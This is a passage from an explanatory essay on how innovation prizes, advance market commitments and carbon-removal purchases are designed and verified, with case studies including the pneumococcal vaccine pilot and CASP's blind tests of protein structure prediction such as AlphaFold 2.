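A change like this can cost an entrant money even if it looks neutral. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of winning the whole $10 million, so its expected winnings are $1 million. The organisers then move it to a smaller division with a $2.5 million prize. Its chance of winning doubles to 20%, but its expected winnings fall to $500,000, and it has already spent money on a design that suited the old rules.

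Some competitors complained that the goal was a moving target, and many worried that the organisers were applying the flexible parts of the rules unevenly, but few left. Masur (2014), in *Prizes and Grants*, attributes this to the way the organisers made the changes, which most teams saw as fair and inclusive. Masur doubts that changing the rules this way would work as well with large companies competing mainly for money. That seems right, because a team that wants publicity loses little when the divisions change. When MIT Sloan Management Review's researchers asked these teams why they had entered, winning the prize ranked fifth, behind reasons such as publicity and concern for the environment.

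*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) uses the contest to argue that economic theory has overlooked how hard it is to specify and govern a large prize. Theorists mostly assume that the sponsor can describe the solution in advance and then simply pay for it. Kay's prize managers strongly recommended never changing the rules after the announcement, but rigid rules would have forced the organisers to judge motorcycles against family cars. If organisers keep changing the rules, however, entrants have less reason to believe they will be paid for meeting the current ones, which was Harrison's complaint against the Board of Longitude.

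Burstein and Murray recommend open decisions, collaboration with the entrants and a proper way to settle disputes. In a later article, *Innovation Prizes in Practice and Theory* (2016), they compare prize governance to "experimental" regulation, in which officials revise provisional rules as they learn. The best time to revise is probably between contests, so that entrants don't have to change direction partway through one. In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could complete a desert course, and none did. DARPA doubled the prize and repeated the race in 2005, when all but one of the finalists travelled further than the best vehicle of 2004 and a Stanford team won. DARPA changed the task to driving in a mock city only after that second race.

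This works only if a contest is short enough to repeat. The sponsor of a longer contest could say at the start which rules it might change and when, and let anyone close to meeting the old criterion finish under it. Extending a deadline, as the foundation did for the Moon prize, does less harm than changing a criterion because it takes nothing from the remaining teams. An extension is unfair mainly to those who stayed out or gave up because they expected the original deadline to hold.

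These contests are expensive to run. The car contest relied on the US Department of Energy's laboratories to test the vehicles, and DARPA budgeted $24 million for its city race, including $3.5 million in prizes.

The foundation announced three winners in September 2010. According to Scientific American's *3 next-gen vehicles take the $10-million Automotive X PRIZE*, the Edison2 team won $5 million for its Very Light Car, which had a combustion engine fueled by ethanol. The motorcycle was another winner. None of the three became a mass-market car, although the rules had required a plausible plan for making 10,000 a year. Three months later, Nissan began selling the electric Leaf, which had not been in the contest. American regulators rated it at 99 MPGe, and Nissan eventually sold more than half a million.

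### Tonnes that nobody can weigh

XPRIZE Carbon Removal, launched in 2021 with $100 million from Elon Musk's foundation, asked for a result much harder to measure than the performance of a spacecraft or a car. Teams had to remove at least 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in the final year, after subtracting their own emissions, and keep it out of the air for at least a century. Because the foundation wanted methods that could eventually affect the climate, teams also had to estimate their costs at a million tonnes a year and show a credible route to a billion, a million times the amount required for the demonstration.

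More than 1,300 teams entered. In April 2025 the $50 million grand prize went to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed basalt on small farms, mostly in India. NetZero won $15 million for turning crop waste into a kind of charcoal, Vaulted Deep won $8 million for pumping organic waste deep underground, and UNDO won $5 million for another rock-spreading project.

NetZero can weigh its charcoal and measure the carbon in it, and Vaulted Deep can do much the same with its waste. Nobody can do this for rock spread on a field. Rainwater absorbs carbon dioxide and becomes slightly acidic. As the water dissolves the rock, calcium and magnesium are released and the carbon dioxide turns into bicarbonate, which drains into rivers and eventually the sea. By then the bicarbonate has spread through too much water to collect.

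Teams therefore estimate the tonnes of carbon dioxide removed from how much rock has dissolved. They sample the soil before and after, and compare its calcium and magnesium with an element that hardly dissolves, such as titanium. If the titanium from the rock is still there but 30% of the calcium and magnesium has gone, about 30% of the useful rock has dissolved.

In an invented example, 1,000 tonnes of rock contains 7% calcium and 4% magnesium by weight. Each atom of either metal can hold up to two molecules of carbon dioxide as bicarbonate, so the rock could remove about 299 tonnes of carbon dioxide if all of it dissolved. The table shows the remaining steps, including deductions of 20% for carbon that later escapes or was never captured and 25 tonnes for emissions from grinding and transport.

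| Share of rock dissolved | Carbon dioxide captured | After 20% losses | Net removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 tonnes | 48 tonnes | 23 tonnes |
| 30% | 90 tonnes | 72 tonnes | 47 tonnes |
| 40% | 120 tonnes | 96 tonnes | 71 tonnes |

If soil sampling can only place the dissolved share between 20% and 40%, the largest net figure is three times the smallest. More samples would narrow this range, because random errors tend to cancel out, but they would not correct an error in the 20% deduction, since the team applies the same deduction to every field. Some of the rock may dissolve in acid from fertiliser, which captures no carbon dioxide, and some bicarbonate turns back into carbon dioxide downstream.

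Judges can verify how much rock a team delivered, what it contained and where it went. They can also send their own soil samples to a laboratory and compare treated fields with untreated ones. But they have to rely on models for what happens after the water leaves the field. A figure of 1,000 tonnes is therefore less certain for a rock-spreading team than for one that fills a well.

A sponsor could allow for this by counting only the tonnes that a team has very probably removed. In the example, a cautious judge would credit 23 tonnes instead of 47. This rule would give teams a reason to pay for better measurement, but it would also favour methods that are easy to measure over methods that might do more good.

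The grand prize came to as much as $50,000 for each tonne of the minimum requirement, so the money was obviously for the prospect of removing more. Few people have a reason of their own to buy carbon removal, and the winners' growth depends heavily on purchase commitments from large companies. Vaulted Deep signed one with Microsoft in July 2025 for up to 4.9 million tonnes over 12 years.

### What one demonstration proves

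A successful demonstration proves that the feat is possible with the money and people the winner had. That proof can be valuable when investors or regulators doubt the feat is possible, as many did with private space flight. But a demonstration is very poor evidence of reliability. A craft with a success rate of only 22% per flight would complete two flights in a row about one time in 20. Ruling out a success rate below 90% with the same confidence would take 29 successful flights in a row, and ruling out one below 99% would take 299. No sponsor of a new spacecraft could ask for that many, but a sponsor could pay a second instalment after the tenth or fiftieth flight.

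Cost is easier to test, and the Ansari rules could have required teams to publish what each flight cost. But a prototype's cost is a weak guide to a product's price, because volunteers may have built the prototype and a factory may later make the product for much less. A signed offer to supply a stated number of units at a stated price is better evidence.

Scale is the hardest thing to judge from a demonstration, because a larger version can have problems that the small one never had. The European Commission has also had trouble turning prize results into products. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Role of Inducement Prizes* (2020), a former Commission official said that its first prizes had led to less commercialisation than it expected.

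A demonstration is most useful when someone is already able to manufacture and sell what was demonstrated. In 2011 the foundation awarded a $1.4 million prize, funded by the philanthropist Wendy Schmidt, for recovering spilled oil from the sea. The winner, Elastec/American Marine, had sold oil recovery equipment for years and already had customers and the means to manufacture a new machine. It also had several promising designs that it had never developed. It put ten engineers on them for 60 days and built a machine with grooved spinning discs that collected 4,670 gallons a minute, four times the previous industry standard.

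## Paying for use: advance market commitments

An advance market commitment (AMC) pays for each unit that buyers order, so the sponsor does not have to guess from one demonstration whether anyone will want the product. Donors have used AMCs mainly for vaccines. A company may know how to make a vaccine for poor countries and still doubt that anyone will pay enough for it.

### The hold-up problem

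A vaccine maker has to pay for research, trials and a factory before it sells a dose. Once the company has spent the money, a buyer can offer just above the cost of making each dose, and the company will still do better by accepting than by leaving the factory idle. Economists call this hold-up. If a company expects this to happen, it will build too small a factory, or none.

Suppose a company can build a factory for $300 million and then make 100 million doses for $1 each. Donors value each dose at $5. The doses would be worth $500 million and cost $400 million in total, including the factory, so the factory is worth building. But once it is built, the company and the donors would bargain over the $4 difference between the value of a dose and the cost of making it. If they split this evenly, the company would recover only $200 million of the $300 million it spent on the factory, so it never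 builds it.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, work this out for factories of any size. If the company can keep a share β of the gains from trade, it expands until:

value of one more dose to the donor = production cost + (capacity cost ÷ β)

A company that keeps a share β of the gains behaves as if the cost of capacity were divided by β, so one that keeps half behaves as if capacity cost twice as much as it does. A donor that owned the factory would use the actual cost.

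Buyers have good reasons to bargain hard. In October 2026 Gavi, an alliance that uses donors' money to buy vaccines for poorer countries, announced a deal to cut the price of the malaria vaccine RTS,S by about 40%. Gavi expects to save around $50 million between 2027 and 2029, which can pay for other vaccinations. But companies deciding whether to develop the next vaccine may expect similar pressure to lower their prices.

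### A specification, a price cap and a top-up

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed in 2004 that donors commit money for a vaccine before companies invest in it. The donors publish a specification that the vaccine must meet and promise to top up the price of the early doses until a fund runs out. In return, companies agree to keep their prices close to the cost of production afterwards. Companies recover their investment early, and countries can adopt the vaccine without fearing a steep price rise later.

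The donors must not be able to take the money back. If they can spend the fund on something else once the vaccine exists, the top-up becomes one more thing to bargain over and, in Kremer and colleagues' model, no longer gives the company a reason to invest.

Kremer and colleagues prove that even a binding top-up adds nothing to a sole supplier's incentive to build capacity if the unspent money earns interest. A $1.5 billion fund that adds $3.50 to each dose will cover about 429 million doses. A sole supplier would collect the whole fund in just over two years if it made 200 million doses a year, and in about 14 years if it made 30 million. With interest, the supplier would lose nothing by taking longer.

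Strong competition would help, because a slow company would lose part of the fund to faster rivals. If competition is weak, donors can reserve a share of the fund for each company in proportion to the capacity it promises, so a company that promises little permanently gives up most of the money.

### The pneumococcal pilot

Donors first tried an AMC on pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia. The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that it killed more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion that year, and Gavi launched the scheme in 2009.

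Gavi expected the eligible countries to need 200 million doses a year. It offered ten-year contracts with the price capped at $3.50 a dose. A company that promised X million doses a year received this share of the fund:

share = (X ÷ 200) × $1.5 billion

The company therefore earned $225 million by promising 30 million doses a year, and would have earned $450 million by promising 60 million. It received its share as a top-up of $3.50 a dose, so $225 million covered about 64 million doses, or roughly the first two years' supply. The company received $7 for each of those doses and no more than $3.50 for each of the other 236 million. Over the whole contract, the top-up averaged 75 cents a dose.

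In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, and they raised their commitments as Gavi asked for more. The Serum Institute of India qualified in 2019 and received $75 million of the fund, which corresponds to 10 million doses a year under the formula.

According to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine by 2016, and suppliers were delivering more than 160 million doses a year. By 2018, nearly half the children in the eligible countries were getting all their doses, a higher proportion than in the rest of the world. The paper estimates that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives.

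Those figures describe what the vaccine achieved, but countries might have bought it anyway. Kremer and colleagues therefore compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

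Kremer and colleagues warn that they lack a valid counterfactual. Nobody knows when companies would have developed the vaccines without the AMC, or what they would have charged. They also disclose that they belonged to the expert group that helped design the pilot, which is a reason to look for other assessments.

The final evaluation that Gavi commissioned, completed in 2021, used rotavirus and two other vaccines for comparison. The evaluators concluded that the scheme had increased supply and sped up adoption, although demand might well have been high anyway. They found no evidence that it had sped up research on new vaccines, but it did encourage companies to put several doses in each vial, which lowered the cost per dose. An earlier Gavi evaluation had also found much faster adoption, but noted that other programmes and a strong WHO recommendation had helped.

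The scheme probably brought vaccines to children sooner, but the figure of 67 million infants depends on how similar the two vaccines' prospects were.

### Did donors pay too much?

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) published the most detailed criticism, *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020). MSF objects that donors set the price without knowing what the vaccine cost to make. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the fund and lowered their prices by only about 15% in a decade. By 2020 they were charging at least 36% more than the Serum Institute.

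Kremer and colleagues reply that donors needed to know the lowest price the companies would accept, which can be well above the manufacturing cost. A company may fear, for example, that richer countries will demand the same price. They also argue that paying too little is a much worse mistake than paying too much, because children may then get no vaccine.

This argument depends on what else the money could buy. By their estimate, a dose saves 0.063 years of healthy life, or about 23 days. Suppose donors had offered $2 instead of $3.50, and other health programmes could save a healthy year for $150. The $1.50 saved would then buy about 3.7 days. If the companies refused, the children would lose the 23 days, but donors could spend the $3.55 that each dose would have cost them, including top-up and delivery, on the other programmes. That would recover almost nine days, for a net loss of about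 14. The lower offer is therefore better unless refusal is more than about 25% likely.

If saving a healthy year costs $1,000 elsewhere, the lower offer is worth making only when the chance of refusal is below 2.5%. Kremer and colleagues emphasise cases like this. But the pneumococcal vaccine saved a healthy year for about $83, and Gavi buys many other vaccines, so it may well have been able to save a healthy year elsewhere for closer to $150. Kremer and colleagues also concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both companies kept supplying after the price fell to $2.90. MSF's complaint about the price therefore seems partly right, although donors could not have known in 2009 how low a price the companies would accept.

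Tying money to promised capacity also had a drawback. According to MSF, Pfizer and GSK built only enough to meet their supply agreements, which were based on forecasts that proved too low. Supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, and 23 countries had to delay introducing the vaccine. The 2021 evaluators instead criticised the forecasts as too optimistic, which made manufacturers less confident. Both criticisms could be fair if the forecasts were too low at first and too high later. Either way, the formula gave companies a reason to build capacity but made the amount depend on the sponsor's forecast.

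### Near and distant targets

MSF also argues that donors chose the wrong disease. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and versions covering the strains common in poor countries were already in late trials, so there was little research left to encourage. Kremer and colleagues accept that the target was technologically close, but they see the purpose of an AMC for such a target as getting companies to build enough capacity. By that standard, the choice was reasonable. But because the target was so close, the pilot cannot show whether an AMC would lead companies to develop a vaccine that nobody yet knows how to make, which was the original idea.

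| | Near target | Distant target |
|---|---|---|
| Main investment still needed | Factories | Research, then factories |
| What companies know better than the sponsor | Their production costs | Whether the technology is likely to work |
| Specification | Can describe the product fairly fully | Will probably miss something important |
| Suppliers to reward | Several, for competition and steady supply | Perhaps only the first, since sharing the fund weakens its incentive |

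Political pressure favours products that are close to ready, because politicians want results while they are still in office and a company with an almost finished product has more reason to lobby than one with an early idea. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies may also lobby for a specification that includes their own approach and excludes a rival's. Once donors have set money aside for one disease, the people writing the rules have little reason to save any of it. Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design schemes for different products and compete for the same funds. They raise lobbying as a general risk but do not document a case of it in the pilot.

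American purchases of Covid-19 vaccines came closer to testing an AMC with a distant target. In 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine. The vaccine arrived that December, but companies had little reason to doubt there would be demand, and governments had funded the underlying science for decades. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) concludes from this and the pneumococcal scheme that AMCs need other research funding alongside them.

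Gavi made a smaller promise of this kind in November 2026. It committed to buy up to 1.5 million doses of a candidate vaccine against Bundibugyo virus, a type of Ebola, if trials and regulators support its use, according to allAfrica's *Gavi Signs Agreement With Serum Institute of India to Secure Rapid Access* (2026).

### What a 20-cent co-payment can test

In the pneumococcal scheme, countries generally paid 20 cents towards each dose. Even a small payment like this can matter when the target is distant, because a future vaccine might meet its specification and still cause fevers that deter parents, or come in packages too bulky for a clinic's refrigerator. A country that has to contribute can decline to order such a vaccine, and the donors then pay nothing. Kremer and colleagues compare the co-payment to a "kill switch". It guards against some faults that nobody listed in the specification.

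Co-payments can also deter countries from adopting a good product. Kremer and colleagues calculate that dropping the pilot's 20-cent co-payment would have been worthwhile if it had raised the number of children vaccinated by 5%, even if donors could save a year of healthy life for $150 elsewhere. India did not adopt the vaccine until 2017, and only in five states. Its full participation could have increased the number of children vaccinated by 53%, so even a one-in-ten chance of persuading India to participate would have justified making the vaccine free. For a near target, where trials have already shown how good the product is, the test a co-payment provides is probably not worth the risk of deterring countries.

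### Faking demand

A co-payment tests a product only if the orders are genuine. *Prizes and patents* (Chari, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2012) studies how a sponsor can reward an inventor using market information that the inventor may be able to falsify. If falsifying is impossible, a prize based on sales works better than a patent, because it rewards valuable inventions without a monopoly price. If falsifying costs nothing, sales are no evidence of value and the sponsor should rely on patents. If falsifying is possible but costly, the best scheme may combine prizes and patents.

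Suppose a useful vaccine costs $500 million to develop, so the reward for high sales has to be at least that much. If the reward is exactly $500 million, a company with a worthless vaccine would profit from faking the sales if doing so cost $400 million, but not if it cost $600 million.

Chari and colleagues say that companies could manipulate the pneumococcal AMC. A manufacturer could secretly buy back its own doses, or offer a country cheap antibiotics in return for a larger vaccine order. They derive this from a model and do not report that any company has done either.

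The pilot's rules limited what a company could gain from false orders. Each company's share of the top-up was fixed, so false orders would have brought that money forward without increasing it, although the company would still have earned the ordinary price on every extra dose. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, also handled the purchasing, which made secret buybacks harder. A sponsor can also check for false orders by comparing orders with surveys of how many children have had the vaccine.

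### African vaccine factories

Gavi now uses per-dose payments to influence where companies make vaccines. Africa has about 20% of the world's people but makes about 0.1% of the world's vaccines, and it had to wait for supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. In June 2024 Gavi launched the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator (AVMA), which offers up to $1 billion over ten years. Gavi's *AVMA+ Addendum to Key Terms* (2026) sets out the payments.

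| What the company makes in Africa | Payment on WHO approval | Payment per dose |
|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient, using mRNA or viral vector technology | $25 million | $0.50 |
| Active ingredient of another priority vaccine | $20 million | $0.50 |
| Active ingredient of any other vaccine Gavi supports | None | $0.40 |
| Filled vials only, with the ingredient made elsewhere | $10 million, for priority vaccines | $0.30, up to $1 a vial |

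A company receives the payment on approval if it meets a set threshold, but it receives the payment per dose only if it wins a UNICEF tender and delivers the order. A company making the active ingredient of a malaria vaccine by ordinary methods would get $20 million on approval and $5 million a year for delivering 10 million doses. No company can receive more than $250 million.

A factory that only fills vials would still depend on imported ingredients in the next pandemic. Gavi pays less for filling vials and caps these payments at $50 million per company. It presumably pays for this work at all because it is an easier way to start.

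Companies responded quickly. Gavi's *African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator (AVMA)* (2025) lists 18 expressions of interest, against a target of five, and 13 agreements to transfer technology to African manufacturers. But two years after the launch, Gavi had not paid any manufacturer. Semafor's *Africa's vaccine sovereignty goal is set for its biggest hurdle* (2026) reported in July that Gavi expected to make the first payment in the second half of the year. Slow regulatory approval caused most of the delay.

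The manufacturers are also short of money at the beginning, as were the teams trying to reach the Moon. MedAccess, which is working with Gavi on new ways to lend to them, says some lenders have been reluctant to finance costs incurred before WHO approval. The Clinton Health Access Initiative's *African Vaccine Manufacturing 2026 Supply Landscape* (2026) records three new products on domestic markets since 2024, but also several projects on hold.

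Demand has also weakened, partly because Gavi has reduced its own planned purchases of some vaccines. Because the payment is 50 cents a dose, it does little to help a company with no orders. In July 2026 Gavi's board approved another $189 million, including $139 million to buy African-made vaccines outright. Gavi had said in May that the extra money could buy up to 70 million doses.

### Paying for removed carbon

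Frontier, a group of corporate buyers including Stripe and Google, has applied the idea to removing carbon dioxide from the air. It began in 2022 with a plan to spend about $1 billion by 2030. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) announces funding that brought the total to $1.8 billion, and cites the pneumococcal scheme as the model.

Frontier's *Progress* (2026) gives these figures for October 2026:

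- It had signed contracts worth $679 million for about 1.84 million tonnes, an average of roughly $370 a tonne.
- Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tonnes, or 5% of the total.
- About 64,000 of those tonnes had arrived since November 2025.

Many of the contracts run for years, so the low share delivered does not by itself indicate failure. For its larger purchases, typically $10 million to $50 million, Frontier agrees to pay only when the supplier delivers. It pays in advance for smaller purchases from young companies, usually no more than $1.5 million, so the buyers bear the risk that these suppliers don't deliver. Frontier warns that some of the tonnes may never be delivered.

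Frontier's buyers were the first customers for 26 of the 33 companies it had paid in advance, according to its *Annual update 2024*. This suggests that Frontier helped some of these companies start, although other buyers might have appeared later.

Gavi offered the same terms to any vaccine company that met the specification, whereas Frontier has examined more than 500 companies and chooses which to back. Frontier therefore has to pick likely winners, which pull funding is supposed to make unnecessary, but it can also reject suppliers whose methods look hard to verify. Verification matters because nobody uses a removed tonne of carbon dioxide the way a clinic uses a vaccine, so buyers can't discover through use that a supplier has overstated what it removed. Frontier depends entirely on measurements, which are very uncertain for some methods.

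There is also no obvious buyer once Frontier's money runs out, whereas countries still wanted the pneumococcal vaccine after the AMC. Frontier estimates that removing a billion tonnes a year would require hundreds of billions of dollars annually, mostly through government policy. It plans to spend most of the new money on 10 to 15 large projects, favouring those in places where governments are likely to be paying for removal by the time its contracts end.

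## Testing on unseen cases: CASP and protein structure

Predictions of a protein's shape are easier to check than estimates of carbon removal by rock spreading. A laboratory can often find the protein's real shape by experiment, but a company paying for carbon removal has no true figure to compare with the supplier's estimate. Since 1994 the organisers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which pays no prize money, have tested predictions against unpublished experimental results. In 2020 one entrant's predictions were so accurate that a judge wondered whether it had cheated.

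### From a chain to a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can do, such as carry oxygen or stick to a virus. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, cheaply from a gene, but finding the shape takes expensive laboratory work that can last years and sometimes fails. By 2020, biologists had determined about 170,000 structures, while the number of known proteins had passed 200 million.

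Christian Anfinsen won a Nobel prize in 1972 for work showing that a protein's sequence should be enough to determine its shape. By the early 1990s several groups thought they were close to computing shape from sequence, but other biologists found their methods of little use. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, suggest that some of the reported successes were "postdiction", meaning that the researchers already knew the shapes they were predicting. This need not involve dishonesty. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that testing a method on published structures can bias it towards the known answers even when researchers are careful.

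### How a round works

John Moult, a biologist at the University of Maryland, and several colleagues designed CASP to rule this out. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, describe the procedure, which has changed little since:

1. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have not yet published, or are about to solve, and keep them confidential.
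2. The organisers release the sequences. Research groups usually have three weeks to return their predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours.
3. Each group can submit up to five models of a protein, and says which one it thinks is best.
4. Independent assessors compare the models with the experimental structures. They see only a number for each group, and they cannot compete in a category they judge.
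5. The organisers publish all the models and scores, and everyone meets at a conference.

The organisers run CASP every two years with new proteins. It has a ranking rule, but the best entrants win only an invitation to speak and the attention of their field. Groups that do not submit a description of their method get neither a talk nor recognition from the assessors.

### What GDT_TS measures

The main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test total score. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and measures the distance between the two positions of each residue, or amino acid in the chain. It takes the position of a residue to be that of its alpha carbon, an atom in the chain's backbone. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-millionths of a millimetre, and neighbouring alpha carbons are about 3.8 Å apart.

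GDT_TS is the average of four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 Å of their true position, P₂ is the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. Suppose a model of a ten-residue protein has errors of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.5, 1.8, 2.6, 3.5, 6 and 11 Å.

| Cutoff | Residues within it | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Å | 4 | 40% |
| 2 Å | 6 | 60% |
| 4 Å | 8 | 80% |
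| 8 Å | 9 | 90% |

The average is 67.5. If the worst residue were off by 30 Å instead of 11 Å, the score would still be 67.5, whereas the root mean squared error, which Netflix used, would rise from 4.3 to 9.8 Å. This tolerance is useful because one loose end of the chain should not hide a mostly correct model. For finer comparisons, assessors can use a stricter version called GDT_HA, which *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines with cutoffs of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The same model scores 47.5 on GDT_HA.

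As a rough guide, Lupas and colleagues say that a GDT_TS of 20 is little better than random, 50 means the overall shape is right, and 70 means most of the local detail is right too. They put experimental accuracy at about 95, while CASP's organisers put it at about 90.

A high score reflects only the accuracy of the backbone, not of the side chains that stick out from it and do much of the protein's chemistry. An error where a drug would bind lowers the score no more than an error in a floppy tail. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, also found that larger proteins tend to score lower, mainly because a small error in one part can push distant parts out of place. Assessors therefore also use other measures, including some that *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* describes for details such as hydrogen bonds.

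### From guesswork to AlphaFold 2

In the first round, predictions for proteins with no known relatives were essentially random. Groups did better when they could start from the structure of a related protein, because evolution usually preserves a protein's shape long after the sequence has changed. Over the next few rounds, they learned to find more distant relatives, but from 2002 to 2016 overall progress largely stopped.

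During those years some groups worked on an intermediate problem, predicting which residues touch each other. When one residue mutates, a residue touching it often has to change as well, so mutations that occur together across many related proteins are a clue to the protein's shape. CASP began scoring these predictions separately in 1996. Their accuracy stayed at around 20% from 2000 to 2014, then rose to nearly 50% in 2016 with better statistics and about 70% in 2018 with deep learning. The 2016 improvement had little effect on the main score, but the 2018 improvement had a large one.

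This is close to what Lehman and Stanley mean by a stepping stone, and CASP gave credit for it before it produced better structures. The organisers did not always guess correctly. In 2008 they added a category for refining rough models because they thought detailed simulations of the forces between atoms would be essential for high accuracy, but the 2020 results suggested otherwise. The mistake did little harm to the main contest, since entrants did not have to use refinement.

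Moult said in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that researchers would have stayed with some of their "enthusiasms" for years if CASP had not shown these to be "duds".

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, first entered CASP in 2018 with a program called AlphaFold. The best scores on the hardest proteins rose from about 40 to over 60 that year, and AlphaFold had the best model in about a third of cases. AlphaFold predicted the distances between residues and then built a structure to fit them. The next version, AlphaFold 2, was a single network that predicted the final structure from the sequence, so DeepMind could train every part of it to improve the structure itself instead of an intermediate measure.

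In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4. It scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the test proteins, and other groups did better on only four. On the hardest proteins it usually scored above 80, while the next-best models scored below 60.

The assessors knew the entrant only as group 427. When one of them, Nick Grishin, suggested that the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated, Lupas's team offered as a test a protein whose structure it had failed to find for almost ten years. The team had X-ray measurements from a crystal of the protein, but these contain only part of the information needed to work out a structure. A sufficiently accurate model can supply the rest. AlphaFold 2's model was accurate enough for the team to solve the structure, while the other groups' models had too many local errors. Because the structure was unknown until then, nobody could have leaked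 it. The check also showed that the model was useful for laboratory work, which a high GDT_TS alone could not prove.

### Was the problem solved?

In CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), the organiser Andriy Kryshtafovych said the problem was "largely solved for single proteins". The headline of DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) left out that limit and called the program a solution to a "grand challenge in biology".

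AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences of related proteins, and some biologists objected that a real protein folds without them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues reply that in 2020 it was no less accurate on hard proteins with few known relatives. But DeepMind's larger test found lower accuracy when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences, though some predictions from a single sequence were excellent. The objection matters much less for finding a protein's shape than for understanding the physics of folding.

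Others argued that a solution should also explain how a protein folds. A chain has so many possible shapes that, according to an argument from 1968, it must follow a specific path to the right one. Kryshtafovych and colleagues call this a fallacy, because the chain's energy falls as it folds, which guides it towards its final shape. They add that researchers have designed many proteins without planning a folding path, and these proteins fold properly. This is a good reason to think that researchers can predict the shape without knowing the path. But people may still want to know the path, particularly since, as Scientific American reports, folding problems contribute to Alzheimer's disease and cystic fibrosis.

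What the network has learned is also unclear. In 2020 it correctly arranged the zinc-binding parts of two proteins, although its calculation did not include the zinc. It has therefore learned something general about proteins, but it does not calculate the forces between atoms as a physicist would.

Lupas and colleagues regard the objections about understanding and related sequences as mostly semantic. But they conclude that AlphaFold 2 was not the last step, because a sequence also determines how a protein moves, what it binds to and how it changes when it binds. AlphaFold 2 clearly met CASP's original target of predicting one final structure for each protein, but it did much less for the wider aim of understanding how proteins work.

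Moult said DeepMind chose protein structure prediction because the company could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded. He told Scientific American that it was "not surprising" that the company later moved on. CASP has no set endpoint, but DeepMind seems to have treated matching the accuracy of experiments as one.

### What was still hard in 2024

In the sixteenth round, CASP16, 110 research groups made more than 128,000 submissions. The table combines results from the organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), from Yuan and colleagues, and from *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released the same year as CASP16, also handles molecules other than proteins.

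| What groups had to predict | Result in CASP16 |
|---|---|
| Single domains, the compact units within proteins | Correct overall shape in every case |
| Complexes of several protein chains | High accuracy for slightly more than half, by the leading groups |
| RNA, a relative of DNA | Poor, unless a related structure was available |
| Where a drug-like molecule sits on a protein | AlphaFold 3 came within about 1 Å half the time |
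| How tightly the molecule binds | Weak |
| Proteins with several distinct shapes | One accurate prediction of a new shape, from ten cases |

Antibodies were especially difficult because an antibody and the protein it binds have not usually evolved together, so their sequences lack the paired mutations that help with other complexes. The preprint of *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that each group got only about a quarter of the hardest complexes right. One group did far better on antibodies, with a success rate above 60%, by starting from an older physics-based method of fitting proteins together.

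That is promising, but there were only eight such complexes. A method that really succeeds a quarter of the time would get at least five of the eight right about 3% of the time. If 25 groups had independent methods of that quality, there would be an even chance that at least one would do this well by luck. The group's unusual approach makes luck a less likely explanation, but it would take many more complexes to be sure.

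For RNA, deep learning did no better than older methods. The organisers think the main reason is a shortage of training examples, since the public database added only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

The binding results show how much a correct structure can leave unexplained. Assessors judged predictions of how tightly molecules bind by comparing the predicted order with the real one, using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The best value was 0.42, so about 71% of pairs were in the right order, against 50% for guessing. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) calls such predictions "totally unreliable", which is a little harsh for a first rough sorting but fair for choosing between two similar drugs. Groups did no better when the organisers gave them the real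 structures and let them try again.

Newer systems have improved on the structural part. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company also owned by Alphabet, announced a system that more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together.

Many groups also had trouble picking the best of their own models. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found the same weakness in general-purpose AI agents that write code. The agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases and much less well when they couldn't, but they were barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts.

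### Replacing a saturated test

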